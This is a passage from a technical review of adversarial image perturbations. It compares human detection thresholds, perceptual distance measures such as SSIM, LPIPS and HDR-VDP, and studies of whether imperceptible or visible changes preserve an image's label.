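| Same | Same | Same | 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues | Judge one picture, majority verdict | Faces | Average L2 of 3.5 to 15 | 42% to 99% correct overall | Included in the score | Unknown |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | Pick 20 of 40 | Photographs, all altered | 16/255, four attacks | 30% to 84% | Not measured | Unknown |
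| *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* | Name the animal | Animals, 224×224 | Random noise, L2 of 30 | Not asked (13.4% naming errors) | Not asked (11.6% naming errors) | Does not apply |

The two single-picture studies with known budgets disagree most sharply. At 8/255, people flagged more than 80% of the altered bird pictures in one study but only 27.4% of the pictures altered by M-Attack-V2 in the other.

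Some of this gap comes from differences in how readily people answered "altered". Participants in the M-Attack-V2 test flagged 27.4% of the altered pictures, but they would have flagged about 34% with a false alarm rate of 10%, and about 52% with a rate of 20%. The bird survey probably encouraged people to answer "altered", since most of its pictures were altered and the instructions warned that some changes are hard to see.

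But a difference in readiness to report a change cannot explain the whole gap. For the bird survey to have a d-prime of only 0.88 with 80% hits, its participants would have had to flag about 48% of the unaltered birds. They cannot have flagged that many, because they almost always missed the changes at 1/255. The perturbations on the birds must have been easier to see, or the participants must have been better prepared to see them.

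People reach a d-prime of 0.95 at about 4/255 or less in the bird survey and at slightly more than 8/255 in the M-Attack-V2 test. These thresholds may differ by a factor of only about two, although the hit rates differ by a factor of three.

Several differences between the experiments could produce a factor of two. At a budget of 8/255, M-Attack-V2's root-mean-square change is 6.4 levels, so an attack that moves every value by the full eight levels is 1.25 times as strong. The patterns also differ, and the choice among four attacks showed that pattern matters even at similar strength. Many bird photographs have plain sky or a blurred background, where noise is easiest to find. People in the bird survey also trained on examples of its noise, while the account of the M-Attack-V2 test mentions no examples.

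The size of the pictures on the screen could by itself explain the difference between the two papers' results. People in the bird survey used their own devices, and neither paper reports how large the pictures looked. According to Barten's equation, doubling the size of a CIFAR-10 picture at the same viewing distance makes its finest pattern about three times easier to detect.

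## Whether other distance measures predict visibility better

Pixel norms take no account of how fine a pattern looks, what surrounds it or how far away the viewer sits. Several other image distance measures account for at least one of these. Researchers designed most of them to predict how people rate the quality of a compressed or damaged picture. Setting a budget for adversarial examples requires predicting whether people can detect that the picture has changed. A mild contrast boost, for example, may be easy to detect and still get a good quality rating.

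### SSIM and colour difference

The structural similarity index, SSIM, is probably the best-known quality measure. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, offered it as an alternative to measuring the visibility of errors, on the assumption that human vision is adapted to extracting structure from a scene. SSIM compares two images x and y in small windows, using the formula

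SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is a window's mean pixel value, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two images. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, keep the result stable when the other terms are small. The final score is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1, so 1 − SSIM serves as a distance.

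Because the SSIM formula divides by the variance, the same change lowers SSIM less in textured areas than in flat ones. Random changes of plus or minus eight levels give a 1 − SSIM of about 0.52 on plain grey but 0.02 on a texture with a standard deviation of 40 levels.

CIEDE2000 measures the difference between two colours. It describes each colour by its lightness L, its chroma C (how vivid it is) and its hue H, and combines the differences as

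ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R(ΔC/S_C)(ΔH/S_H)]

The S terms adjust for people's unequal sensitivity to different parts of the colour range, and R corrects a mismatch that mainly affects blues. A value of about 1 is near the smallest difference people can notice between two large patches side by side. To compare images, researchers apply the formula to each pixel and combine the results, as Zhao, Liu and Larson did in their colour-distance attack.

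The table shows both measures for changes to a uniform mid-grey image, with SSIM windows seven pixels wide. Each change alters every value in the image by eight levels. The last column gives the estimates from Barten's equation for the example screen at 57 centimetres.

| Change | 1 − SSIM | CIEDE2000, average per pixel | Contrast, as a multiple of detection threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform brightening | 0.002 | about 3 | no pattern |
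| Stripes 40 pixels wide | 0.07 | about 3 | 21 |
| Stripes 8 pixels wide | 0.33 | about 3 | 68 |
| Stripes 1 pixel wide | 0.52 | about 3 | 11 |

CIEDE2000 cannot distinguish these changes because it compares one pixel at a time. SSIM can, but it ranks the stripes in the wrong order. It gives the one-pixel stripes the largest distance, though they are the hardest of the three patterns to see. It gives the widest stripes a small distance because most of its windows fall inside a single stripe, where only the brightness has changed.

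### Measures built on models of vision

Larson and Chandler's most apparent distortion measure, MAD, dates from 2010 and has two stages. The first looks for faint errors. It weights the difference between the images by a contrast sensitivity function, allows for masking, and gives a value D for the visible error. The second stage deals with obvious damage. It filters both images into bands of different frequency and orientation and measures how far the statistics of those bands have changed, which gives a value A. The final score is

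MAD = D^α × A^(1−α)

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as D grows. The first stage therefore dominates near the detection threshold, and the second gains influence as the damage becomes plainer.

HDR-VDP and ColorVideoVDP are visibility predictors that take the display and the viewing distance as inputs. They convert pixel values to light and split the images into frequency bands. They then scale the difference in each band by people's sensitivity to that frequency, reduce it where the picture would mask it, and pool the results. HDR-VDP-3 can output the probability that an observer detects a difference at each point. ColorVideoVDP also covers colour and movement, but it outputs a quality score.

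### Distances between network features

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares what a neural network computes from two images. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), Zhang, Isola and colleagues pass both images through an image classifier such as AlexNet and record the activations (the intermediate results) at several layers. At each position in a layer, they scale each image's vector of activations to length 1. They subtract one vector from the other, multiply each entry by a weight, square the results and add them up. They average these sums over the positions in each layer, then add the layer averages to get the distance.

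The weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of them on 64-by-64-pixel patches, mostly by asking which of two distorted patches was closer to the original. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. Unweighted distances from three classifiers agreed with people 67% to 69% of the time, compared with about 63% for both L2 and SSIM.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a detection test, in which people saw an original and a distorted patch for one second each and said whether they were the same. Methods that did well on the first test tended to do well on this one, with a correlation of 0.93. But participants called 72% of the distorted patches different, which means many of the distortions were well above threshold. Zhang and colleagues also checked only whether a method could order pairs from most to least confusable, and did not look for a distance at which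 people begin to notice a change.

### Tests against detection thresholds

*Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision* (Hammou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 measures against human detection thresholds. Each measure compared a plain field with the same field plus a faint pattern, at many frequencies and contrasts. A good measure should give the same output for all patterns at the same multiple of their human threshold, such as twice the threshold. The score is the correlation between the measure's output and that multiple. Two further tests added the pattern to a grating or to noise, to see whether the measures predict masking.

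| Measure | Pattern on a plain field | Pattern on a grating | Pattern on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR (a rescaled L2) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MAD | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

On a uniform field, SSIM and MAD did worse than a simple pixel error. SSIM was too sensitive to fine patterns, as in the stripe example. MAD's low score is more surprising because MAD has a detection stage. It may have scored low because that stage assumes a different number of pixels per degree from the 60 in this test. LPIPS predicted masking very well without being trained on masking data, but it was most sensitive at the wrong frequencies.

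ColorVideoVDP's result of 0.89 is partly due to its use of the castleCSF model, which also supplied the human thresholds. HDR-VDP-3 has the best overall record in the table and is one of the few measures that accept physical units. Most of the 34 measures ignore how large the image looks.

Another of their findings helps explain why quality and detection need different measures. Near threshold, people are far more sensitive to some frequencies than to others. At high contrast this difference mostly disappears, so coarse, medium and fine patterns of equal contrast look about equally strong. None of the 34 measures reproduced this change. A measure tuned to ratings of severe damage could therefore weight frequencies wrongly for barely visible changes.

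### Ratings of adversarial images

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues collected ratings of adversarial images for *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*. They cropped 12 ImageNet photographs to 299 by 299 pixels and used Inception v3 to attack each with six methods at five strengths, which gave 360 altered images. The strengths ranged from changes nobody should notice to severe damage.

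Eighteen observers rated the images in a calibrated room, in three sessions of up to 20 minutes. They knew that the original was always on the left and the altered image on the right. They rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible), with 4 meaning perceptible but not annoying. Fezza and colleagues averaged the ratings for each image and compared the averages with 15 quality measures and three norms. Before computing the linear correlation and the typical error, they fitted a curve that converts each measure's values to the rating scale.

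| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation | Typical error (rating points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.977 | 0.973 | 0.28 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 | 0.36 |
| SSIM | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.42 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 | 0.53 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.61 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 | 1.12 |

MAD ranked first on every criterion, and L-infinity, the norm behind the 8/255 budget, ranked last by a wide margin. L-infinity probably did poorly because some of the attacks limit L2 instead. These attacks can change a few values a lot and most values very little, so the perturbation can have a large L-infinity norm even when the image looks almost untouched.

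By rank correlation, L2 ties with PSNR for second place among the 18 measures in Fezza and colleagues' table, ahead of SSIM. For L2, the table therefore doesn't support their conclusion that Lp-norms are unsuitable and that quality measures are a solid alternative. L2 and PSNR tie because, for images of equal size, PSNR is L2 on a logarithmic scale, so the two rank images identically. The gap in their linear correlations must come from how well the fitted curve suited each scale.

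The viewing distance is also ambiguous. The paper gives it as about seven times the picture height. If "picture" means the 299-pixel photograph, observers sat about 65 centimetres away and saw 37 pixels per degree. If it means the whole 27-inch screen, which the paper describes as full HD, they sat about 2.35 metres away and saw 132 pixels per degree. The finest pattern in the photographs would then have 66 cycles per degree, well beyond the average observer's limit of 47. The correlations might be quite different under the other reading, because moving back hides fine noise more than coarse noise.

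### Why the condition numbers disagree with the ratings

Sen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about SSIM. Their condition number κ, which would be 1 for a perfect measure, was at most 20.3 for the L3 norm and 24.2 for L-infinity. For 1 − SSIM, it ranged from about 11,800 to 255,500, depending on the photograph and the method of calculation.

Sen and colleagues also tested distances between network features, using the 2,048 activations in the last hidden layer of Inception v3. With Euclidean distance, κ was between 329 and 704. This is not a test of LPIPS, which uses several layers and retains spatial position. They also attacked Inception v3, so the attacks were bound to change its features a lot. On the macaw image, the median just noticeable change in feature distance was 13.6 for projected gradient descent and 1.8 for scattered red dots.

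The very large κ values for SSIM come largely from changes to very little of the picture. Two of the ten directions changed only the red value of one pixel. With the seven-pixel windows that Sen and colleagues used, one pixel belongs to at most 49 of about 85,800 windows. Reducing the score in all 49 to zero would lower the average by only 0.0006. A faint attack on the whole picture, by contrast, lowers the score in nearly every window. The L1 norm has a very large κ for much the same reason.

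The 360 rated images contained no such tiny changes, so nothing in that experiment could expose the problem. The ratings also covered a very wide range, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. Suppose that people see one kind of attack at a third of the strength they need for another, and that ratings follow the logarithm of strength relative to threshold. A measure that ignores the difference between the attacks is then wrong by a factor of three at threshold. If the strengths are spread evenly over a 200-fold range on a logarithmic scale, its correlation with the ratings is still 0.94. (The one-step attack's strengths did cover a 200-fold range.)

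The two results are compatible. MAD and even L2 can sort adversarial images from faint to severe, but that doesn't give them the fixed visibility threshold that a budget requires.

Recent quality measures also lack evidence from detection thresholds. *JLD* (2026) proposes a new distance and tests it on pairs of damaged pictures whose average ratings differ significantly. The new distance picks the better-rated picture 93.3% of the time, barely more often than DISTS, an older distance based on network features, at 93.0%. The figure is 82.9% for LPIPS, 81.2% for PSNR and 78.4% for SSIM. The test measures only how well each distance ranks quality.

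### Attacks limited by a learned distance

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the norm in the attack problem with LPIPS, without the learned weights. The attacker may change the image in any way that keeps its LPIPS distance from the original within a limit. They built two attacks. Perceptual projected gradient descent is the usual iterated attack with its steps and limit measured in LPIPS. The Lagrangian attack penalizes exceeding the limit and raises the penalty until the image stays within it.

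Participants on Mechanical Turk compared pairs of ImageNet pictures to test how well the distance matches human vision. Each picture appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank screen in between, and participants answered "same" or "different". They gave about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven attacks at three strengths. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. The table gives the results for four of the attacks.

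| Attack | Limits | Pairs called different |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 7%, 11%, 39% |
| Recolouring | 0.03, 0.06, 0.12 | 14%, 42%, 75% |
| Perceptual projected gradient descent | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 7%, 9%, 25% |
| Lagrangian | LPIPS of 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 14%, 27%, 45% |

With a false alarm rate of 4.1%, the yes/no formula gives a d-prime of about 0.5 at 4/255 and 1.5 at 8/255. The formula is only approximate for a comparison of two pictures, but it puts the usual threshold between those budgets, close to the thresholds in other detection studies. Laidlaw and colleagues made each attack against a classifier trained to resist it, so the perturbations may look different from those that fool an ordinary model.

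Across the attacks and strengths, average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of image pairs that people called different, a higher correlation than for L2 or SSIM. LPIPS is therefore a better guide to visibility than a pixel norm for comparing different kinds of attack. Training against LPIPS-limited attacks also improved defence. The best model trained this way classified 32.5% of test images correctly under every one of five other attacks, compared with 12.3% for the best model trained against norm-limited attacks.

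In the last two rows of the table, at the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, participants called 27% of pairs different for the Lagrangian attack and 9% for the other. The Lagrangian attack had the higher share at every limit. One attack may have used more of its allowance, but the limit is still a poor guide to what people will notice.

A learned distance is also open to attack, because it comes from the same kind of network as the classifiers it is supposed to help test. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, checked whether ordinary attacks on classifiers also disturb LPIPS. Its researchers took perturbations that fooled a VGG classifier and added them to other pictures. The error rate was 99% on the intended pictures and 7% on the others. LPIPS distances based on VGG were generally larger for the intended pictures. When LPIPS was based on AlexNet or SqueezeNet instead, this difference nearly vanished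 for projected gradient descent but remained for attacks that move brightness between neighbouring pixels.

The comparison isn't perfect, since a perturbation that follows the edges of one picture may be easier to see on another. A visible change with a small LPIPS distance would be a more worrying failure, and an attacker who knows that LPIPS is being used can search for such a change directly.

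### Robust perceptual metrics

Researchers have tried to make learned distances harder to fool. *LipSim* (2023) uses a network whose output provably cannot change by more than its input does, measured in L2. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025), Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues further trained CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, so that perturbations of up to 4/255 would have little effect on its output.

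Each distance was used to judge which of two pictures is more like a third, and was scored by how often it agreed with people. When the third picture was attacked with changes of at most 4/255, agreement fell from 96.2% to 0.5% for DreamSim, a leading learned distance, and from 85.1% to 32.8% for the most resistant version of LipSim. For one of the new CLIP distances, it fell only from 92.3% to 81.9%. The extra robust training also improved agreement on unaltered pictures, though such training usually reduces accuracy.

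These numbers measure similarity, which in this dataset includes pose, viewpoint and the number of objects, so they are weak evidence about detection. *LipSim* reports results only for similarity choices because the dataset's same-or-different judgments had not been released. Using the new CLIP distances to set a budget is also circular, because training them to disregard changes of up to 4/255 assumes that such changes don't matter. Participants in Redgrave and Czajka's survey, however, identified most of the bird pictures altered by that amount.

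### A smaller learned distance is not proof of lower visibility

An L1 budget allows an attacker to make a few very large changes, so Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, added a cap on the change to each value. On ImageNet pictures with an L1 budget of 20, one attack fooled a standard classifier on 89% of images without a cap and 85% with a cap of 4/255. They also measured LPIPS, a learned distance, though they are careful about what such a distance can establish. The 4/255 cap reduced the median LPIPS distance by about 68%. For a second attack, a cap of 8/255 reduced it by 38%.

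They tested no observers, and they state that these reductions do not show that the changes are invisible to people. The changes probably are harder to see, since the pooling models described earlier also predict that many small changes are harder to see than a few large ones. But how much harder depends on where the changes fall, and a 68% drop in LPIPS doesn't correspond to any particular drop in d-prime.

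### What a replacement budget would have to specify

A budget based on visibility would allow an altered image x if

D(x, x₀, V) ≤ τ

where D is the chosen measure, V the viewing conditions and τ the limit. V has to include the image pixels per degree, the luminance of the screen and any scaling. A benchmark cannot control how people will look at its images, but it could assume a close viewer and a bright screen, so that the limit errs on the side of caution.

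The limit τ should correspond to a stated level of human performance on a stated task, such as a d-prime of 1 for the typical observer. The distance measure D also needs an exact definition, because SSIM values depend on the window size and LPIPS values depend on the network.

The harder requirement is to show that D has roughly the same value at threshold for very different changes to the same image. The test set should include noise, smooth shading, small local changes, small shifts, and perturbations from an attack designed to change the picture as much as possible while keeping D low. HDR-VDP-3 and ColorVideoVDP are the obvious candidates because they already accept V as an input, but neither Fezza and colleagues nor Sen and colleagues tested them.

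Attackers must also be able to search within the new limit, because trimming an ordinary attack's finished perturbations to fit it can make a model look far more robust than it is. On CIFAR-10, one attack succeeded on 4% of images when Shirian and colleagues trimmed its finished perturbations to a cap of 16/255, and on 92% when they applied the same cap during the search.

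## Invisible changes and changes that keep the label

Being invisible and preserving the label are separate properties of a perturbation, so even a distance that predicted detection perfectly would not tell us whether an altered picture still shows the same thing. The table has an example of each combination, assuming viewers can compare the altered picture with the original.

| | People keep the original label | People give a different label |
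|---|---|---|
| People do not notice the change | A photograph altered by 2/255, which people call different from the original hardly more often than an exact copy | One tiny step in a gradual change from a 3 to a 5, at the point where it stops being a 3 |
| People notice the change | An animal photograph under heavy random noise, in which people can still name the animal | A handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change |

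The last example comes from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). The top right cell is not empty, although early work on adversarial examples more or less assumed that it was.

### Whether an invisible change must keep the label

Szegedy and colleagues argued that imperceptible changes do not normally alter an image's class. This is compelling for a single pair of images, because if someone cannot tell them apart with both in view, nothing in the images could lead that person to call one a 3 and the other a 5.

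A clear 3 from MNIST can be turned into a clear 5 by changing one pixel by one grey level at a time. There are 784 pixels, and each needs at most 255 steps, so the whole change takes at most 199,920 steps, none of which anyone could notice. Let O(x) be the label people give image x, and let x₀, x₁, …, xₙ be the images in the series, from the 3 to the 5. If O(xₖ) = O(xₖ₊₁) at every step, then O(x₀) = O(xₙ), and the 3 and the 5 have the same label. They don't, so at least one unnoticeable step must change the label.

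This is the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Tramèr and colleagues include a label for unreadable images in their definitions, but that doesn't solve the puzzle, because the series must still pass from "3" to "unreadable" at some step.

The argument depends on a sharp boundary. The share of people who answer "3" probably falls from nearly everyone to nearly no one over thousands of steps, and no single step changes it much. An invisible change then keeps the label in a looser sense, because it hardly alters how people answer. But a benchmark stores one label per image, so its boundaries are sharp even if human judgment changes gradually.

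An attacker also cannot walk along the series, because a budget limits the distance from the original and not from the previous step. The problem is therefore confined to images that start out close to a boundary. Tramèr and colleagues measure that closeness as the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different class:

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ over all δ for which people give x + δ a different class

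Invisible changes to x keep its label if people would notice every change that alters its class. This condition surely holds for a sharp photograph of a horse, but it may fail for a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, or for a blurry animal 32 pixels wide.

The claim also holds only if "invisible" means that people can't tell the original and altered pictures apart when they see them side by side. Someone who sees only the altered picture may notice nothing wrong even if an editor has replaced a bird with a pineapple. A low detection rate for pictures shown alone is therefore not evidence that the original label still applies.

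### Obvious noise often leaves the label alone

A change can be visible and still preserve the label. In the experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, people named animals about as well in pictures with random noise of roughly 20 grey levels added as in clean ones. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of up to 64 grey levels on MNIST partly because people could still read the digits.

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* used changes of 32 levels, chosen so that people would notice them but still name the picture correctly if given enough time. It also says that adversarial examples are commonly misunderstood to be imperceptible by definition. A visible change can still be adversarial, for example if added grain makes a model label a cat as a dog.

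### What people call images within a norm budget

A norm budget that allows visible changes might still guarantee that the image keeps its label. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific. They ran separate studies for L0, L2 and L-infinity, each with three groups. One group saw unaltered images, the second saw altered images that fooled a classifier but were not meant to mislead people, and the third saw images altered to mislead both the classifier and people.

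Each participant labelled 25 images, choosing from ten classes, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The images appeared at their original size and at two and four times that size. All the attacks targeted the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues.

| Study | Size of the change | People per group | Correct: unaltered | Correct: meant to fool only the model | Correct: meant to fool people too |
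|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | On average 4.9% of pixels in the second group and 4.5% in the third | 73, 59, 69 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 25, 38, 36 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1, or about 25 levels | 36, 31, 32 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the L0 test, the second group saw images made with the saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues, capped at 15% of the pixels. The third group saw digits that a member of the team had redrawn by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. This third group gave the original label only 3% of the time, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. They were nearly as confident as the people who saw unaltered digits (4.19 against at most 4.47), so they were evidently reading a different digit.

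For L2 and L-infinity, a program made the second and third groups of images, using the structural similarity index to keep the second group close to the originals and push the third group away from them. Confidence fell to about 3 in the third group, compared with 4.3 or more for unaltered pictures. Many of the third group's images had probably become hard to recognise as anything.

The two CIFAR-10 budgets are large by current standards, and the L-infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues took that limit from Goodfellow and colleagues, who had applied it to preprocessed pixel values, where it probably meant a change about half as large. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. This concern doesn't apply to the L0 study, because its changes were about as large as those in earlier attacks.

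Sharif and colleagues tested whether people could name what an image showed, not whether they could detect that it had been changed. They reasoned that if separate groups disagree about what two images show, the images must look different, and that if the groups agree, the images are probably similar. Inferring a difference from disagreement is safe when accuracy falls from 95% to 3%. Inferring similarity from agreement is weak, because a digit can be readable and still look altered, as in Papernot and colleagues' test. Sharif and colleagues still call the second group's condition "adversarial and imperceptible". They later say that naming is only a proxy and that future work should test whether people can spot the alteration.

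They argued that the budgets permit images that people would label differently, not that earlier attacks were visible. An attack program searches for images that fool the model, and it may never find the ones that also mislead people.

### When the class changes and the model's answer does not

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for changes within the budget that alter an image's true class but not the model's answer, the opposite of an ordinary adversarial example. They call the results invariance-based adversarial examples. A defence that keeps its answer constant throughout the budget will get every such image wrong.

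The L0 method starts from a digit, such as an 8, and searches the training set for the closest digit of another class, such as a 3, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It lists the pixels that differ substantially between the two, groups them into clusters and tries adding different combinations of clusters to the 8. It then uses a generative model to pick the result that looks most like a real 3. The simpler L-infinity version moves every pixel's value towards the other digit's as far as the budget allows.

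Tramèr and colleagues, the same five researchers, also tested a larger budget and images made by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. They counted an attack as successful if at least 70% of the people who labelled an image chose the same new digit.

| Change to MNIST digits | Made by | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels on average | Program | 55% |
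| L-infinity, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The 55% figure is probably a little high. Tramèr and colleagues report that people agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images, agreed on the old one for 34 and reached no consensus on 18, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues also report 34 and 18, but they give the first number as 48 in their text and 55% in their table. They also give two figures, 14 and 21, for the L-infinity attack at 0.3. The higher figures may include images where the new digit got the most votes but no consensus. By either count, changing about 3% of the pixels often turns one digit into another.

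These changes are easy to see on a black background. They belong in the bottom right cell of the first table, so they aren't evidence about whether invisible changes keep the label. But they undermine the old reason for large MNIST budgets, that a classifier could recover the digit by rounding every pixel to black or white. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 with grey strokes added that people read as a 4. Rounding removes the strokes, so the classifier would answer 1 when people see a 4.

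Tramèr and colleagues also tested a 2019 defence with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can change the model's correct answer. On the 100 images generated by a program at that budget, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 images made by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it treats the original label as correct for every image within the budget.

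Training a model to resist larger changes seems to make this problem worse. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks of the same design with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and agreement with people on the class-changing images fell as the budget rose. Their comparison between published defences and an undefended network is less convincing. On the L0 images, their undefended network agreed with people 80% of the time, and the defended ones between 27% and 58%. But the undefended network in the 2019 paper agreed only 54% of the time, which is within the defended networks' range.

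### Why one L2 budget cannot fit both kinds of change

Both papers illustrate the problem with ImageNet photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues show two changes to a picture of a tennis ball: one with an L2 norm of 24.3 that leaves the picture looking almost the same, and one with a norm of 23.2 that removes the ball, leaving a strawberry. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch with a pineapple at a norm of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. They also show that random noise of equal norm does not remove the animal in either picture.

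Both papers call the noise imperceptible, but neither tested whether people can see it. If the tennis-ball photograph is 224 pixels wide, a norm of 24.3 is a root-mean-square change of 16 grey levels, which people might well see in smooth areas. The examples work even if the noise is visible, because they only require that it leave the image's correct label unchanged.

Such cases are unavoidable when objects are small. Changing every value in a 14-by-14-pixel patch by half the range is enough to paint over a small ball, and the L2 norm of that change is about 12.1. Changing every value in a whole 224-by-224 photograph by eight levels gives about the same norm.

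Tramèr and colleagues argue more generally that every choice of budget leaves room for one of two errors. Suppose some change of size ε*(x) alters the true class of x, and a larger change does not. A model trained to keep its prediction only up to ε*(x) may still misclassify x after the larger change. A model trained with a bigger budget learns to keep its prediction after the smaller change, even though the class is now different.

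A better distance would avoid this only if every image were closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Finding such a distance is as hard as classification, because anyone who had one could label new images without error by storing one example of each class and choosing the nearest. Measuring visibility is easier, since it requires a model of what the eye can resolve but not the ability to tell a pineapple from a goldfinch.

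### The human check at 8/255

The MNIST budgets are much larger than 8/255, so these results may not apply to it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They attacked a very robust classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which made it misclassify 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a model that accepts images, labelled those altered images, and the three people then labelled the originals.

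If people would have labelled the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked images comes from this calculation. If the estimate is right, even a model that classified images exactly as people do could not get a perfect score.

Bartoldson and colleagues also counted images individually, accepting the original label if at least two of the four labellers chose it or if one chose it with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, or about 280, most of the labellers made the same wrong choice as the classifier. Those images seem to show a different object, and the rest are unclear.

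The attack probably isn't responsible for the full 10%. An average of 90.46% means that people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 altered images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy was 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals. If they mean percentage points, people labelled about 89% of the originals correctly and disagreed with the dataset on 11% even before the attack. The attack would then account for about 6.6% of the test set. That figure may be slightly high, because the labellers had already studied an altered version of each image before they saw the original.

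Three colleagues are a small sample, and they knew what the study was about. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the common assumption that changes of 8/255 always keep the label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) makes that assumption explicitly. It calls changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 imperceptible, based on example pictures, and concludes that they keep the label.

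The choice of classifier may explain part of the disagreement. Addepalli and colleagues note that attacks on robust models tend to produce features of another class, at least at large budgets. Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a much more robust model than any Addepalli and colleagues trained. As defences improve, a larger share of the attacks that still beat them may also confuse people.

### Training a model to treat the two kinds of change differently

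Addepalli and colleagues accept that, at a budget of 16/255, some changes to CIFAR-10 pictures alter the class and others do not. Ordinary adversarial training treats both kinds alike, so if an attack makes a frog look partly like a deer, the model is still trained to output "frog". When the researchers raised the training budget in Mądry and colleagues' method from 8/255 to 16/255, accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 81% to 65%.

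Their alternative trains normally up to 12/255 and then alternates between two kinds of example:

- For changes that should keep the class, the attack pays a penalty for increasing the LPIPS distance from the original. The model learns to give the same answer as for the original.
- For changes that may alter the class, the attack has no such penalty. The model learns to give a blend of its answers for the original and for a more strongly altered version, so it can become less sure that the picture shows a frog.

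With a large network, this method matched the best earlier method's accuracy of about 85% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy rose from 56.2% to 58.0% at a budget of 8/255. At 16/255, it rose from 30.9% to 35.3% against two attacks that Addepalli and colleagues judged to preserve the image's class.

Nobody labelled the altered images, however, and training used the model's own predictions in place of human judgment. The usual LPIPS network could not distinguish the two kinds of change, so Addepalli and colleagues computed the distance with the robust model they were training. The resulting model resists specific attacks better, but this doesn't establish that it changes its answer where people would.

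Addepalli and colleagues also suggest that low-contrast pictures change class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones. Their examples fit the idea, though they ran no experiment with people. If they are right, a single budget for a whole dataset will be too large for low-contrast pictures and too small for high-contrast ones.

### People can be influenced by changes they overlook

A person may respond slightly differently to a changed picture even if they don't notice the change and give the picture the same label. Two studies measured this effect.

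In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, 38 people saw each picture for less than a tenth of a second, then a burst of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. The 32-level perturbations pushed an ensemble of ten classifiers towards the wrong choice. As a control, people also saw each kind of picture with its perturbation flipped upside down, which keeps the noise equally strong but no longer matches it to the picture.

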